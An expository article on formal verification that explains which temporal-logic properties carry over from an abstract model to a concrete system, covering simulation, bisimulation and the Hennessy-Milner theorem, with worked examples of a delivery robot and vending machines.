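# Which temporal properties carry over from an abstract model to the real system

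## Transition systems, temporal logic and abstraction

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a computer system behaves as its designers intend. In model checking, one of its main methods, an engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and a precise requirement, and an algorithm checks whether the model meets the requirement. Many requirements, called temporal properties, concern the order of events in time. For example, two trains must never occupy the same stretch of track, and every request to a server must eventually get an answer. Most real systems have too many states for an algorithm to go through, so engineers usually check a smaller, abstract model instead. Whether they can then infer that the result holds for the real, concrete system depends on the property.

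Abstraction is needed because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables and components, since each extra bit of memory can double it. Grumberg explains this problem, called state explosion, in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking* (2022). An early model checker of 1983 handled a communication protocol with 20 states. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) reports that better data structures had since made it possible to handle more than 10^100 states, and that adding abstraction made it possible to verify a processor circuit with 64 registers of 64 bits each, which has more than 10^1300 reachable states. Language models have even more states. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024), Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues showed that a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens is equivalent to a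 Markov chain (a system that moves at random, with odds that depend only on its current state) on roughly T^K states. For GPT-3, they put the number of transitions with nonzero probability at about 10^9632. Most of these states are contexts that grammar and sense rule out, but the number of plausible contexts, as estimated in *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026), still grows exponentially with the window. A program with a single unbounded integer variable has infinitely many states, so no computer can list them all.

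### States, steps and runs

A transition system has a set of states, a set of possible steps between them, and labels that record which basic facts hold in each state. Some of the states are marked as initial. In *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement*, Piribauer and Zschuppe (2026) write it as a tuple (S, →, I, AP, L), where S is the set of states, → is the step relation, I is the set of initial states, AP is the set of basic facts, and L maps each state to the facts true in it. A run is an infinite sequence of states s₀ s₁ s₂ … in which each state can step to the next. Much of the literature calls a run a "path" and the corresponding sequence of labels a "trace".

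Every state must have at least one successor, so that every run can continue forever. A program that halts is modeled as repeating its final state. A state may have several successors, and the choice between them represents whatever the model does not determine, such as a user's input or the order in which processors run.

In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, the paper that brought temporal logic into program verification, Pnueli (1977) described systems by their states, transition relation and initial state. He remarked that this description is general enough to fit programs that drive robots, and even biological systems, as long as they change in discrete steps.

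The example throughout is a delivery robot. It is either at its dock or away from it with a battery charge between 0 and 100, and it starts away with charge 100. While away, it loses one unit per step if its charge is above 20 and docks in one step if its charge is 1 to 20. It would stay where it is if its charge were 0. Once docked, it leaves in one step with charge 100. The basic facts are "docked", "high" (away with charge 21 to 100), "low" (away with charge 1 to 20) and "empty" (away with charge 0).

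This robot never has more than one possible next state, so it has exactly one run from the start: 100, 99, 98 and so on down to 20, then the dock, then 100 again. The run passes through 81 away states and the dock, so the concrete system has 82 reachable states. The states with charge 0 to 19 are defined but never reached.

### Temporal logics

Temporal logics add operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". X p means that p holds at the next state of a run. F p means that p holds now or later, and G p means that p holds now and at every later state. The formula p U q, read "p until q", means that q holds at some point and p holds at every point before it. A means "on every run from here", and E means "on some run from here".

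A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single run. G p means "always p" and F p means "eventually p". A system satisfies a formula when every run from an initial state satisfies it, so every LTL formula has an implicit A ("for all runs") in front of it.

In computation tree logic (CTL), each temporal operator must come directly after an A (for all runs) or an E (for some run), so "always p" becomes AG p and "eventually p" becomes AF p. CTL can also express that p can always still be reached, which is written AG EF p. For the robot, AG EF docked means that at every point of every run, some continuation leads to the dock.

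No LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF p, which says that p can always still be reached. Two small systems show this. The first starts in a state labelled "waiting", which can step to itself or to a state labelled "done", and the "done" state can only repeat itself. The second system adds another state labelled "waiting", which the initial state can step to and which can only repeat itself. Both systems produce the same sequences of labels, either "waiting" forever or "waiting" for a while and then "done" forever, so no LTL formula can distinguish them. But AG EF done is true of the first system and false of the second, because a run of the second can enter the added state, from which "done" can't be reached.

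Researchers once disagreed about which kind of logic suits verification. Leslie Lamport had argued that linear time was the better basis for reasoning about concurrent programs. In *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited* (1986), Emerson and Halpern replied that his argument rested on a comparison of two particular logics, and defined a richer one, CTL*, in which A or E can stand before any linear-time formula. CTL* includes both LTL and CTL, neither of which contains the other. Emerson and Halpern agreed that linear time is generally adequate for checking existing programs, since such checks usually concern what holds on all runs. Branching time is useful when a specification must guarantee that certain alternatives exist.

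The difference between "all runs" and "some run" matters more for abstraction than the difference between LTL and CTL. Two fragments of CTL* separate these cases. ACTL*, the universal fragment, allows only the quantifier A, and ECTL*, the existential fragment, allows only E. Both allow negation only on basic facts. Without this restriction, a formula could use one quantifier to express the other, because "it is false that p always holds on every run" means the same as "some run reaches a state without p". The negation of any ACTL* formula is therefore equivalent to an ECTL* formula. Every LTL formula can be written in ACTL*, because its implicit quantifier is A and its negations can be moved inward to the basic facts.

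| Formula | Meaning | LTL | CTL | ACTL* | ECTL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG p | p holds at every point of every run | yes, as G p | yes | yes | no |
| AF p | every run reaches p | yes, as F p | yes | yes | no |
| AG EF p | p can always still be reached | no | yes | no | no |
| EX p | p may hold at the next state | no | yes | no | yes |
| A(GF p → GF q) | on every run where p holds infinitely often, q does too | yes, without the A | no | yes | no |

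Some theorems concern the mu-calculus, which builds temporal operators from least and greatest solutions of recursive equations. It can express every CTL* property and some that CTL* cannot.

### Safety, liveness and fairness

A second division, which cuts across the first, concerns how a run can violate a property. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the standard formal definition of this distinction in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a property P as a set of infinite runs, and a program has the property when all its runs belong to the set.

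P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning with no continuation in P. A violation can therefore be detected after finitely many steps. The usual example is mutual exclusion, which requires that two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation in P. No finite observation can refute such a property, because the required event may still happen. Examples are termination and the guarantee that every request eventually gets service.

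Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. "The robot does not run empty before it docks, and it does dock" combines a safety part with a liveness part, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let Q be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L consist of all runs that are in P or outside Q. The intersection of Q and L is P. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence has a continuation in L. If the sequence has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations lie outside Q, because Q is the smallest safety property containing P, and so they are all in L.

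Safety and liveness properties also require different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and remains true after every step. "Docked, or away with charge at least 20" is an invariant of the robot, and it rules out an empty battery. A liveness proof uses a ranking function, a measure of remaining work that cannot decrease forever. On the robot's actual run, when it is away with charge c, it has c − 19 steps left until it docks. This number starts at 81 and falls by one with each step.

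Strictly, these definitions apply to sets of runs, and a formula such as EX p does not describe a set of runs. In practice, people use "safety" and "liveness" more loosely. The lecture slides *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* (2022) classify AG p as universal safety, AF p as universal liveness, EG p as existential safety and EF p as existential liveness, with AG EF p as a mixture of universal safety and existential liveness.

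Liveness properties often fail only because the model allows unfair scheduling. In Pnueli's model of a concurrent program, a scheduler picks one processor at each step, and the step relation allows it to ignore the same processor forever. A program waiting on that processor never finishes. Pnueli therefore required fair scheduling, in which no processor waits forever while it is able to run. Such fairness conditions restrict attention to runs in which certain things happen infinitely often. One common version, GF enabled → GF executed, requires that a step which is possible infinitely often also occurs infinitely often. A verifier then checks only whether the fair runs have the desired property. The proof depends on this fairness assumption, so someone has to justify it for the actual scheduler.

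### The robot in three states

The abstraction of the robot keeps the dock as it is and merges the away states into three groups by label: high, low and empty. This reduces the 102 concrete states, reachable or not, to four. One abstract state can step to another whenever some concrete state in the first can step to some concrete state in the second. This construction is called existential abstraction. High can step to itself, because charge 100 can become 99, and to low, because 21 can become 20. Low steps to docked, and docked steps to high. Empty steps only to itself and no other state steps to it, so three abstract states are reachable.

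Every concrete step has a counterpart in the abstract model, so the abstract model allows every behaviour of the robot. It is an over-approximation, which means it may also allow behaviours that the robot cannot produce.

The property "never empty", AG ¬empty, holds in the abstract model because none of the three reachable states is labelled empty. It also holds in the concrete system, whose charge never falls below 20. The abstract check gave the right answer with much less computation.

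The property "eventually docked", AF docked, holds for the real robot, which docks after 81 steps. It fails in the abstract model, where one run stays in high forever and never docks. The first 80 states of that run match the real robot's behaviour, but the real robot never spends an 81st consecutive state in high. An abstract run with no corresponding concrete run is called a spurious behaviour. This one arises because merging the states discarded the falling charge, which guaranteed progress.

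The formula EX low, "the next state may be low", is true at the start of the abstract model because the robot is in high and high can step to low. It is false for the real robot, which starts with charge 100 and goes to 99. The abstract step from high to low exists because of a different real state, charge 21. Piribauer and Zschuppe give a similar example with a counter x that goes up or down by one, where "in three steps x may be 0" is true in a coarse abstraction but becomes false when they split its groups more finely.

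The last two mismatches have different consequences. If the abstract check of "eventually docked" fails, the engineer still doesn't know whether the property holds for the real robot. If the abstract check of "the next state may be low" succeeds, the engineer would wrongly conclude that the real robot has that property. A property is preserved if its truth in the abstract model guarantees its truth in the concrete system, as with "never empty". Strong preservation also requires the converse, so that a failure in the abstract model is a failure in the concrete system too. Clarke and colleagues found that insisting on this exact match generally allowed very little simplification.

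A property can hold in both systems without being preserved by the abstraction. AG EF docked, "the dock can always still be reached", is true of both robots. Suppose a fault makes the real robot jam when its charge is exactly 57 and stay in that state forever. The abstract model does not change, because other high states still supply the steps from high to high and from high to low. The abstract robot can still always reach its dock, but the real one jams after 43 steps and can no longer reach it.

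## Bisimulation and full branching-time logic, from 1971

Ruling out mismatches like the one caused by the fault at charge 57 requires an abstract model that resembles the concrete system more closely than an over-approximation does. If the model and the system are bisimilar, every CTL* formula has the same truth value in both. Bisimulation grew out of simulation, a simpler relation that the computer scientist Robin Milner introduced around 1970 to compare programs.

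### Simulation between programs

Programmers often store data in an awkward form for speed but think of it in its natural form. In an unpublished memo of 1970, which the historical essay *where simulation came from* (2025) reproduces, Milner described a program that replaces every occurrence of a character in a text with another text. Given "foo", "bar" and the character "o", it produces "fbarbar". The real program works on arrays of characters, while the programmer has in mind an ideal program, never written, that works on strings. Milner made the correspondence between the two explicit and showed that if the ideal program is totally correct, so is the real one.

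Total correctness includes termination, which is a liveness property. Termination carries over here because Milner's programs are deterministic. Once the steps of the two programs match, the real program must stop when the ideal one does.

The published version, Milner's *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (1971), treats programs that simulate each other as equivalent. Such programs may differ in how they store data or control the order of their steps, but they share roughly the same algorithm. The definition came from automata theory, where it was called weak homomorphism. Milner's main addition was a proof method in which one writes down the set of pairs of corresponding states and checks each pair one step ahead, without having to reason about whole runs.

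For transition systems, Katoen (2007), in *Simulation Preorder*, defines a simulation of system 1 by system 2 as a relation R between their states that meets three conditions:

- For every initial state s of system 1, there is an initial state t of system 2 with (s, t) in R.
- If (s, t) is in R, then s and t have the same labels.
- If (s, t) is in R and s can step to s′, then t can step to some t′ with (s′, t′) in R.

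Applying the last condition repeatedly matches any run of system 1 with a run of system 2 that has the same labels. Pairing each state of the robot with its group gives a simulation of the robot by its abstract model, and the same method works for every existential abstraction that merges only states with equal labels. Milner used "simulation" in the opposite direction, so that the real program simulated the ideal one.

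### Bisimulation

A bisimulation is a relation R that meets these conditions in both directions. If (s, t) is in R and t can step to t′, then s must also be able to step to some s′ with (s′, t′) in R. Every initial state of system 2 must also be related to an initial state of system 1. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation contains the pair. Pairing each robot state with its group does not give a bisimulation, because the abstract state "high" can step to "low", but the robot with charge 100 cannot step to any state in the "low" group.

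The definition is equivalent to a game between an attacker and a defender. They start from a pair of states with the same labels. In each round the attacker chooses one of the two systems and makes a step in it, and the defender must answer with a step in the other system that reaches a state with the same labels. The defender loses if it cannot answer and wins if it can keep answering forever. Noll and Thiemann (2025) state the theorem that two states are bisimilar exactly when the defender can win however the attacker plays. A bisimulation is a set of positions from which the defender can win. The simulation game has the same rules, except that the attacker must always move in system 1.

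To prove two systems bisimilar, it is enough to give one such list. Sangiorgi (2012), in *An Introduction to Bisimulation and Coinduction*, gives a small example with labels on the steps instead of the states. One system has an a-step from P₁ to P₂ and a b-step back. The other has an a-step from Q₁ to Q₂, a b-step from Q₂ to Q₃ and an a-step from Q₃ back to Q₂. The pairs (P₁, Q₁), (P₂, Q₂) and (P₁, Q₃) prove the systems bisimilar. The first two pairs are not enough on their own, because the b-steps from P₂ and Q₂ lead to P₁ and Q₃. Adding (P₁, Q₃) completes the proof, since the a-steps from that pair lead to P₂ and Q₂, which are already paired.

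Milner at first defined the equivalence differently, building it up level by level in his 1980 book on communicating processes. All states are equivalent at level 0, and two states are equivalent at level n + 1 if each can match the other's steps with successors that are equivalent at level n. States are equivalent overall if they are equivalent at every level. David Park was reading the book while staying at Milner's house, and at breakfast he objected that "this isn't a maximal fixed point". Milner recalled this in an interview quoted in *Robin Milner, 1934-2010* (Jeffrey, 2011).

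Park (1981) defined bisimilarity as the greatest fixed point of a function F on relations. Given a relation R, F(R) contains the pairs of states that have the same labels and can match each other's steps with successors related by R. A relation R is a bisimulation exactly when it is a subset of F(R). Enlarging R can only make matching easier, so F is monotone, and by a standard theorem there is a greatest relation with F(R) = R. This relation is the union of all bisimulations. The least fixed point would not work as a definition because, when every state has a successor, it is the empty relation, which does not even make a state equivalent to itself.

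Milner's level-by-level definition starts from the set of all pairs and applies F repeatedly. On finite systems, this reaches the greatest fixed point after finitely many rounds, but when a state has infinitely many successors, the levels may never reach it. Jeffrey considers the lack of a proof technique more important than this technical defect, since the definition gave no reason to look for a single relation and check it.

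Sangiorgi (2011) recounts in *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* that researchers in modal logic and set theory discovered bisimulation independently at about the same time.

### Three vending machines

The usual example of systems with the same runs but different behaviour is a pair of vending machines for tea and coffee. Every state is labelled "ready", "paid", "tea" or "coffee", and each machine returns to "ready" after serving a drink.

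- The free-choice machine has one "paid" state, which can step to "tea" or to "coffee".
- The preset machine has two "paid" states, and inserting a coin may lead to either. One can step only to "tea" and the other only to "coffee".
- The faulty machine also has two "paid" states. One can step to either drink and the other only to "tea".

All three machines produce the same sequences of labels (ready, paid, one of the drinks, ready again, and so on), so no LTL formula distinguishes them. A customer who wants coffee would notice a difference, because inserting a coin in the preset or faulty machine may lead to a state where coffee is no longer available.

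The free-choice machine simulates the preset machine, because its single "paid" state can match any step from either of the preset machine's "paid" states. The preset machine does not simulate the free-choice machine, because neither of its "paid" states can step to both drinks.

The free-choice machine and the faulty machine simulate each other. The faulty machine can always answer a coin by entering its good "paid" state, and the free-choice machine can match everything the faulty one does. They are still not bisimilar. The attacker inserts a coin in the faulty machine and moves to the state that offers only tea. The defender has to move to the "paid" state of the free-choice machine. The attacker then switches machines and steps from "paid" to "coffee", and the defender cannot match this step. The attacker could not switch in two separate simulation games, because each game would require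 staying with the machine picked at the outset.

The attacker's winning strategy translates into the formula EX ¬EX coffee, meaning "there is a possible next state from which coffee cannot come next". This is true of the faulty machine when it is ready and false of the free-choice machine. Moving the negation inward gives EX AX ¬coffee, which mixes the quantifiers E and A. Any formula that separates these machines has to mix them, because systems that simulate each other satisfy the same ACTL* and ECTL* formulas.

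Katoen compares the three relations on finite systems with |S| states and M steps:

| Relation | Logic on which related systems agree | Cost of checking the relation | Cost of computing the smallest equivalent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same traces | LTL | PSPACE-complete | none given |
| Each simulates the other | ACTL* and ECTL* | polynomial time | proportional to M · \|S\| |
| Bisimilar | CTL* | polynomial time | proportional to M · log \|S\| |

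Bisimilar systems always simulate each other, and systems that simulate each other always have the same traces. Trace equivalence is the weakest of these three relations but the hardest to check. Checking it is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. An algorithm has to compare whole sequences to check trace equivalence, whereas it can check the other two relations one step at a time. Park showed that the three relations coincide when both systems are deterministic, because there is then never a choice of how to match a step.

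### The Hennessy-Milner theorem

Bisimilarity is a relation between states, and temporal logic is a language for describing them. De Nicola and Vaandrager remark that a direct correspondence between an equivalence and a logic adds confidence in both. Hennessy and Milner (1980), in *On observing nondeterminism and concurrency*, gave the first such correspondence for bisimilarity. Their logic is very small. With labels on states, its formulas consist of basic facts, "not", "and" and EX. (In the original version the labels are on the steps, and ⟨a⟩φ means that some step labelled a leads to a state where φ holds.)

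The theorem has two parts. Bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas. Conversely, if every state has finitely many successors, states that satisfy the same formulas are bisimilar.

The proof of the first part is by induction on the length of the formula. Bisimilar states s and t have the same labels, so they agree on basic facts. If they agree on two formulas, they also agree on their negations and their conjunction. Suppose EX φ holds at s. Then s can step to some s′ where φ holds. Since s and t are bisimilar, t can step to some t′ that is bisimilar to s′. Because φ is shorter than EX φ, the induction hypothesis implies that φ holds at t′, so EX φ holds at t. The same argument works from t to s.

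For the converse, let R contain all pairs of states that satisfy the same formulas. We show that R is a bisimulation. Related states have the same labels, because basic facts are formulas. Suppose (s, t) is in R and s can step to s′, but no successor of t satisfies the same formulas as s′. Let t₁, …, tₙ be the successors of t. For each tᵢ, some formula φᵢ is true at s′ and false at tᵢ (a formula that differs the other way can be negated). Then EX(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ) is true at s and false at t, which contradicts the assumption that s and t satisfy the same formulas.

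Finite branching is needed only in this last step. If t had infinitely many successors, the conjunction would be infinitely long, which the logic does not allow. The theorem fails in that case. Take an initial state labelled "running" that has, for every n ≥ 1, a successor from which the label changes to "stopped" after exactly n steps. Let a second system have all these branches and one more, which keeps running forever. A formula with k nested EX operators depends only on the first k steps, and over k steps the endless branch looks like any branch that stops later. No formula of the logic therefore separates the two initial states. But the attacker wins the game by stepping into the endless branch, because the defender must then pick a branch with some fixed n, and n steps later the labels differ. Milner's levels also make the two initial states equivalent, so the example shows the gap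 that Park had noticed. Allowing infinite conjunctions in the logic closes this gap.

When two states are not bisimilar, a checking tool can explain the difference with a formula that holds in one state but not the other. Martens and Groote proved in *Computing minimal distinguishing Hennessy-Milner formulas is NP-hard, but variants are tractable* that finding the shortest such formula is NP-hard in general, though some variants of the problem are tractable.

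### All of CTL*

Each formula in Hennessy and Milner's logic describes only a fixed number of steps, so the logic cannot express "always" or "eventually". Browne, Clarke and Grumberg (1988) extended the first half of the theorem to all of CTL*, for finite systems. They first showed that if s and t are equivalent, then every run from s has a corresponding run from t, built one step at a time, with equivalent states at every position. They then completed the proof by induction on formulas. If some run from s satisfies ψ, the corresponding run from t does too, because G, F, U and X depend only on what holds at the positions of the run.

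Since CTL* includes negation, a bisimilar abstract model gives strong preservation for every property in the logic, meaning that the property holds in the abstract model exactly when it holds in the real system. This includes liveness properties, existential properties, formulas that mix path quantifiers, such as AG EF docked, and fairness conditions such as A(GF p → GF q).

Browne and colleagues defined their equivalence by levels, as Milner had, so they needed finite systems. In the infinite example, the two initial states are equivalent at every level, but the formula AF stopped is true of the system without the endless branch and false of the other. With Park's definition, equivalent states satisfy the same CTL* formulas in infinite systems too.

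For the converse, they showed that CTL is already strong enough. For every finite system there is a single CTL formula that is true of exactly those finite systems that are bisimilar to it. For the free-choice vending machine, if every state has exactly one of the four labels, this formula works:

ready ∧ AG(ready → AX paid) ∧ AG(paid → EX tea ∧ EX coffee ∧ AX(tea ∨ coffee)) ∧ AG(tea ∨ coffee → AX ready)

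Each part lists the steps that must exist from a kind of state and excludes all others. This method is harder to apply when different states have the same label, because the formula then needs another way to identify them. Browne and colleagues describe each state by the tree of its possible futures, cut off at a depth large enough for any two inequivalent states to have different trees. Such a depth always exists in a finite system.

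It follows that if any CTL* formula is true of one finite system and false of another, some CTL formula is too. That CTL formula may depend on the pair of systems, so this is consistent with the fact that CTL* can express properties that no single CTL formula can, such as A(GF p → GF q). An abstract model that agrees with the real system on every CTL formula must therefore be bisimilar to it, and so agrees with it on every CTL* formula as well.

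### Computing the smallest bisimilar model

The natural way to build a bisimilar abstract model is to merge all states that are bisimilar to each other. The result, called the bisimulation quotient, is an existential abstraction in which every state in a group, not just some state, can make the group's steps. Ranzato and Tapparo's *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation* identifies this quotient as the coarsest grouping of states that strongly preserves CTL. Any coarser grouping merges two states that some CTL formula distinguishes.

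Algorithms compute the quotient by partition refinement. They first group states by label. They then choose one group as a "splitter" and divide every group, including the splitter itself, into the states that can step to the splitter and those that cannot. They repeat this until no group divides. Paris Kanellakis and Scott Smolka gave an algorithm of this kind in 1983 that takes time proportional to M · |S|. In 1987 Robert Paige and Robert Tarjan reduced this to M · log |S|. When a group divides in two, their algorithm uses only the smaller part as a new splitter and works out the effect of the larger part from stored counts. Each new splitter containing a given state is at most half the size of the last one that contained it, so a state can belong to only about log₂ |S| splitters. For a system with a million states and ten million steps, their algorithm takes about 2 × 10⁸ operations instead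 of about 10¹³.

The quotient can be much smaller than the original. Suppose the robot also counts its trips, restarting from 0 after 999, and nothing else depends on the counter. The system then has 82,000 reachable states, but states that differ only in the counter are bisimilar, so the quotient has at most 82 states.

The model cannot be reduced below these 82 states, even if the only labels are "docked" and "empty". Partition refinement starts with two groups of reachable states, the dock and the 81 away states. Only charge 20 can step to the dock, so it splits off. Then charge 21 splits off because it alone can step to charge 20, and so on up to charge 100. After 80 splits, every state is in its own group. This happens because formulas can use X to count steps. A robot with charge 57 reaches the dock after exactly 38 steps and a robot with charge 58 after 39, so a formula with 38 nested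 EX operators separates them. Browne and colleagues also studied CTL* without X, which cannot count steps this way. With X, an engineer who cares only whether the robot ever runs empty still has to keep all 82 states, because bisimulation also preserves formulas about exact timing.

Partition refinement in its basic form also needs a complete list of the concrete states and steps. It runs quickly on a system that fits in memory, in time M · log |S|, but it is impractical for the processor circuit with more than 10^1300 reachable states.

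A system with infinitely many states may have no finite bisimulation quotient. For example, suppose a program starts with an arbitrary natural number, counts down to 0 and stays there, and its only label, "zero", marks the state 0. From n, the program first reaches 0 after exactly n steps, so no two numbers are bisimilar and refinement never ends. Every finite abstraction of this program therefore merges two numbers that some CTL formula distinguishes.

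## Simulation and universal properties, from 1983

Even when a finite bisimulation quotient exists, computing it may not make checking faster. Baier and Katoen (2008), in *Principles of Model Checking*, cite studies by Kathi Fisler and Moshe Vardi in which merging bisimilar states made systems drastically smaller, but minimizing and then checking them took significantly longer than checking the originals.

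A verifier who needs only universal properties can use a much coarser model. For the countdown program, merging all the positive numbers gives a model with two states, "positive" and "zero". Positive can step to itself or to zero, and zero can step only to itself. The property "once at zero, always at zero", AG(zero → AG zero), is easy to check on two states. It then holds for the program too, whatever number the program starts from, because every ACTL* property that holds in an abstract model also holds in any concrete system the model simulates. This is the central theorem about simulation.

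### Why universal properties carry over

Let R be a simulation of the concrete system by the abstract model, and assume for now that every state has a successor. It is enough to show that if (s, t) is in R, every ACTL* formula that holds at t also holds at s. The result for whole systems follows because R relates every concrete initial state to an abstract initial state.

The proof relies on every concrete run from s having a matching abstract run from t, with related states at every position. In an existential abstraction, the matching run is the sequence of groups that the concrete run passes through.

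The rest is an induction on formulas, for related states and matched runs together:

- **Basic facts and their negations.** Related states have the same labels, so they agree on these.
- **"And" and "or".** If the parts carry over, so does the whole.
- **Temporal operators.** Suppose the abstract run satisfies p U q. Then q holds from some position n, and p holds from every earlier position. By the induction hypothesis, the same is true of the concrete run at the same positions. The arguments for X, F and G are similar.
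- **The quantifier A.** Suppose Aψ holds at t. Take any concrete run from s and the abstract run from t that matches it. The abstract run satisfies ψ, because all runs from t do, so by the induction hypothesis the concrete run satisfies ψ as well. Since this works for every concrete run from s, Aψ holds at s.

Only the last case uses the matching of runs, and the argument fails there if E replaces A. If Eψ holds at t, some abstract run satisfies ψ, but a simulation does not guarantee a matching concrete run. This is why EX low was true of the abstract robot but false of the real one.

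The theorem covers liveness as well as safety. In *Branching Time Model Checking and Abstraction*, Veith gives the example of a traffic light that turns from red to green to yellow and back to red. The abstraction merges green and yellow into "go", which can step to itself or to red. Red can step only to go, so AG AF ¬red, "the light is always eventually not red", holds in the model and therefore holds for the real light. The real light also satisfies AG AF red, but the model does not, because it can stay in go forever. Spurious loops like this are the usual reason a true liveness property fails in a finite model.

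*Simulation Quotienting* (Katoen, 2006) states the converse for finite systems without terminal states: t simulates s if every ACTL formula true at t is also true at s. A relation weaker than simulation therefore cannot guarantee that all ACTL properties carry over. If a finite model does not simulate the system, some ACTL formula is true of the model but false of the system, and the attacker's winning strategy in the simulation game yields such a formula.

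### Existential properties go the other way

Existential properties carry over from the concrete system to the abstract model because each concrete run has a matching abstract run. If some concrete run from s satisfies ψ, the matching abstract run from t satisfies it too. More generally, every ECTL* formula true at s is true at t. This also follows from the theorem, since the negation of an ECTL* formula is equivalent to an ACTL* formula.

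An existential property that fails in the abstract model therefore fails in the concrete system. If the model has several initial states, the property should fail at all of them. For example, EX docked is false in the abstract robot's initial state, so the real robot cannot dock in its first step. A security engineer can rule out an attack in the same way, by checking that no abstract run leads to a leaked key. To prove that an attack is possible, the engineer needs a concrete run or a model with under-approximating steps.

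| Form of the property | If it holds in the abstract model | If it fails in the abstract model |
|---|---|---|
| ACTL*, such as AG ¬empty | it holds in the concrete system | no conclusion |
| ECTL*, such as EX docked | no conclusion | it fails in the concrete system |
| Mixed, such as AG EF docked | no conclusion | no conclusion |

A mixed property can hold in the model and fail in the system, as in the example of the robot that jams at charge 57. It can also fail only in the model, when a spurious step leads the model into a state from which it cannot return to the dock.

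### LTL and inclusion of runs

LTL properties carry over whenever the abstract model can produce every sequence of labels, or trace, that the concrete system can. The concrete traces are then a subset of the abstract ones, so an LTL formula that is true of all the abstract traces is also true of all the concrete ones. Simulation implies this inclusion because it matches each concrete run with an abstract run that has the same labels.

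Trace inclusion does not imply simulation. The preset vending machine has the same traces as the free-choice machine but does not simulate it, so some of the preset machine's ACTL properties do not carry over. For example, the preset machine satisfies AG(paid → AX tea ∨ AX coffee), which means that once the customer has paid, only one drink can come next. The free-choice machine does not satisfy this property.

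A verifier checking only LTL properties could therefore accept more models by testing for inclusion instead of simulation, but testing for inclusion takes much more computation. An algorithm can compute the largest simulation by listing all pairs of states with equal labels, then deleting a pair (s, t) whenever s has a step that t cannot match using the pairs still on the list. With |S| states, there are at most |S|² deletions. According to Katoen, a simple version takes time proportional to M · |S|³, where M is the number of steps. A better version, which records the pairs that each deletion affects, takes time proportional to M · |S|, plus the time for comparing labels.

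Trace inclusion, like trace equivalence, is PSPACE-complete. The standard method follows a concrete run and tracks the set of states the abstract model could be in after producing the same labels. A model with 20 states has about a million such sets, whereas two systems with 20 states each have only 400 pairs of states.

Grumberg, Kupferman and Sheinvald, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Simulation of Data-Parameterized Systems*, note that people who prefer to specify systems by their traces still use simulation as a quick sufficient test for trace inclusion. The difference in difficulty is even larger for the systems they study, finite models with variables that range over an infinite domain, such as message numbers. For these models, their algorithm checks simulation in time exponential in the number of variables, while trace inclusion is undecidable. An existential abstraction needs neither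 test, because its construction guarantees that it simulates the concrete system.

### Systems that can get stuck

The proof assumed that every state has a successor. A state without one is called terminal. Baier and Katoen describe a deadlock as occurring when the whole system is in a terminal state although at least one component could still continue, typically because the components are waiting for each other.

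A terminal state has no steps to match, so any abstract state with the same labels simulates it. Suppose the robot's software freezes at charge 57, and an engineer models this by giving that state no successor. The fault-free robot simulates the frozen one, because it can match all 43 steps that the frozen robot makes. "Eventually docked" is true of the fault-free robot, but the frozen robot never docks. (If the definition of AF considers only infinite runs, the formula is even true of the frozen robot, which has no infinite runs.)

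If the concrete system can get stuck, simulation guarantees only safety properties. These carry over because any violation occurs within finitely many steps, and simulation still matches every finite run. For example, if the frozen robot could run empty, the fault-free robot could too.

The full theorem holds again if a stuck state is allowed to repeat itself forever. The frozen robot then stays in "high" forever, but the fault-free robot reaches "low" 37 steps after charge 57. The fault-free robot therefore no longer simulates the frozen one, and the engineer cannot use it to prove that the frozen robot docks.

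Freedom from deadlock does not carry over from the abstract model to the real system. It requires every reachable state to have a next step, which is the mixed property AG EX true. An abstract state has a next step if any real state in its group has one, even if others are deadlocked. Clarke and colleagues point out that the engineer has to prove a stronger progress property instead, such as that every request eventually gets an answer. In a footnote, one of them remarks that this is the better goal anyway, preferring "systems that will do something useful to those that might".

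### Computing the model from the program

In 1983 Joseph Sifakis studied which maps between two systems' sets of states preserve the truth of formulas when a suitable homomorphism relates the systems. Clarke, Grumberg and Long proved the preservation theorem for ACTL* and combined it with an automatic way to build abstract models. They presented this work in 1992 and published it in full in 1994.

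In their method, the engineer chooses a function for each variable that maps its values onto a smaller set, such as "even" and "odd". Together these functions form a surjection h from concrete states to abstract states. A transition system on the abstract states approximates the program if it meets two conditions:

- If s is an initial state of the program, h(s) is an initial state of the model.
- If s can step to s′, then h(s) can step to h(s′).

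The minimal abstraction has only the initial states and steps that these conditions require. It is the same as the existential abstraction, and it is the most accurate model for a given h. A model with extra steps is less accurate, but it still simulates the program, so the theorem still applies.

This freedom is useful because computing the minimal abstraction exactly can require a representation of all the concrete steps, which may be too large to build. Clarke and colleagues avoid building it by working from the program text. They translate the program into a logical formula that relates the current values of the variables to the next ones, which they mark with a prime. For example, a loop that computes the parity p of a binary number b repeatedly adds the last bit of b to p, ignoring carries, and then shifts b to the right. One pass through the loop becomes:

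b ≠ 0 ∧ p′ = p ⊕ lastbit(b) ∧ b′ = shift(b)

The minimal abstraction has a step if some concrete values from the corresponding groups make this whole formula true. The approximation checks each elementary condition separately, so the compiler needs only an abstract version of each basic operation. This can introduce extra steps, because different concrete values may satisfy different conditions. Suppose h merges the numbers 0 to 9 into "digit". No number satisfies x = 3 ∧ x = 4, but 3 satisfies the first condition and 4 satisfies the second, so the approximation allows a step that requires both. Clarke and colleagues proved by induction on the formula that the approximation never omits a step of the minimal abstraction.

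The grouping defined by h is a congruence if replacing values with others from the same groups never changes whether an elementary condition holds. The approximation then equals the minimal abstraction and satisfies the same CTL* properties as the program.

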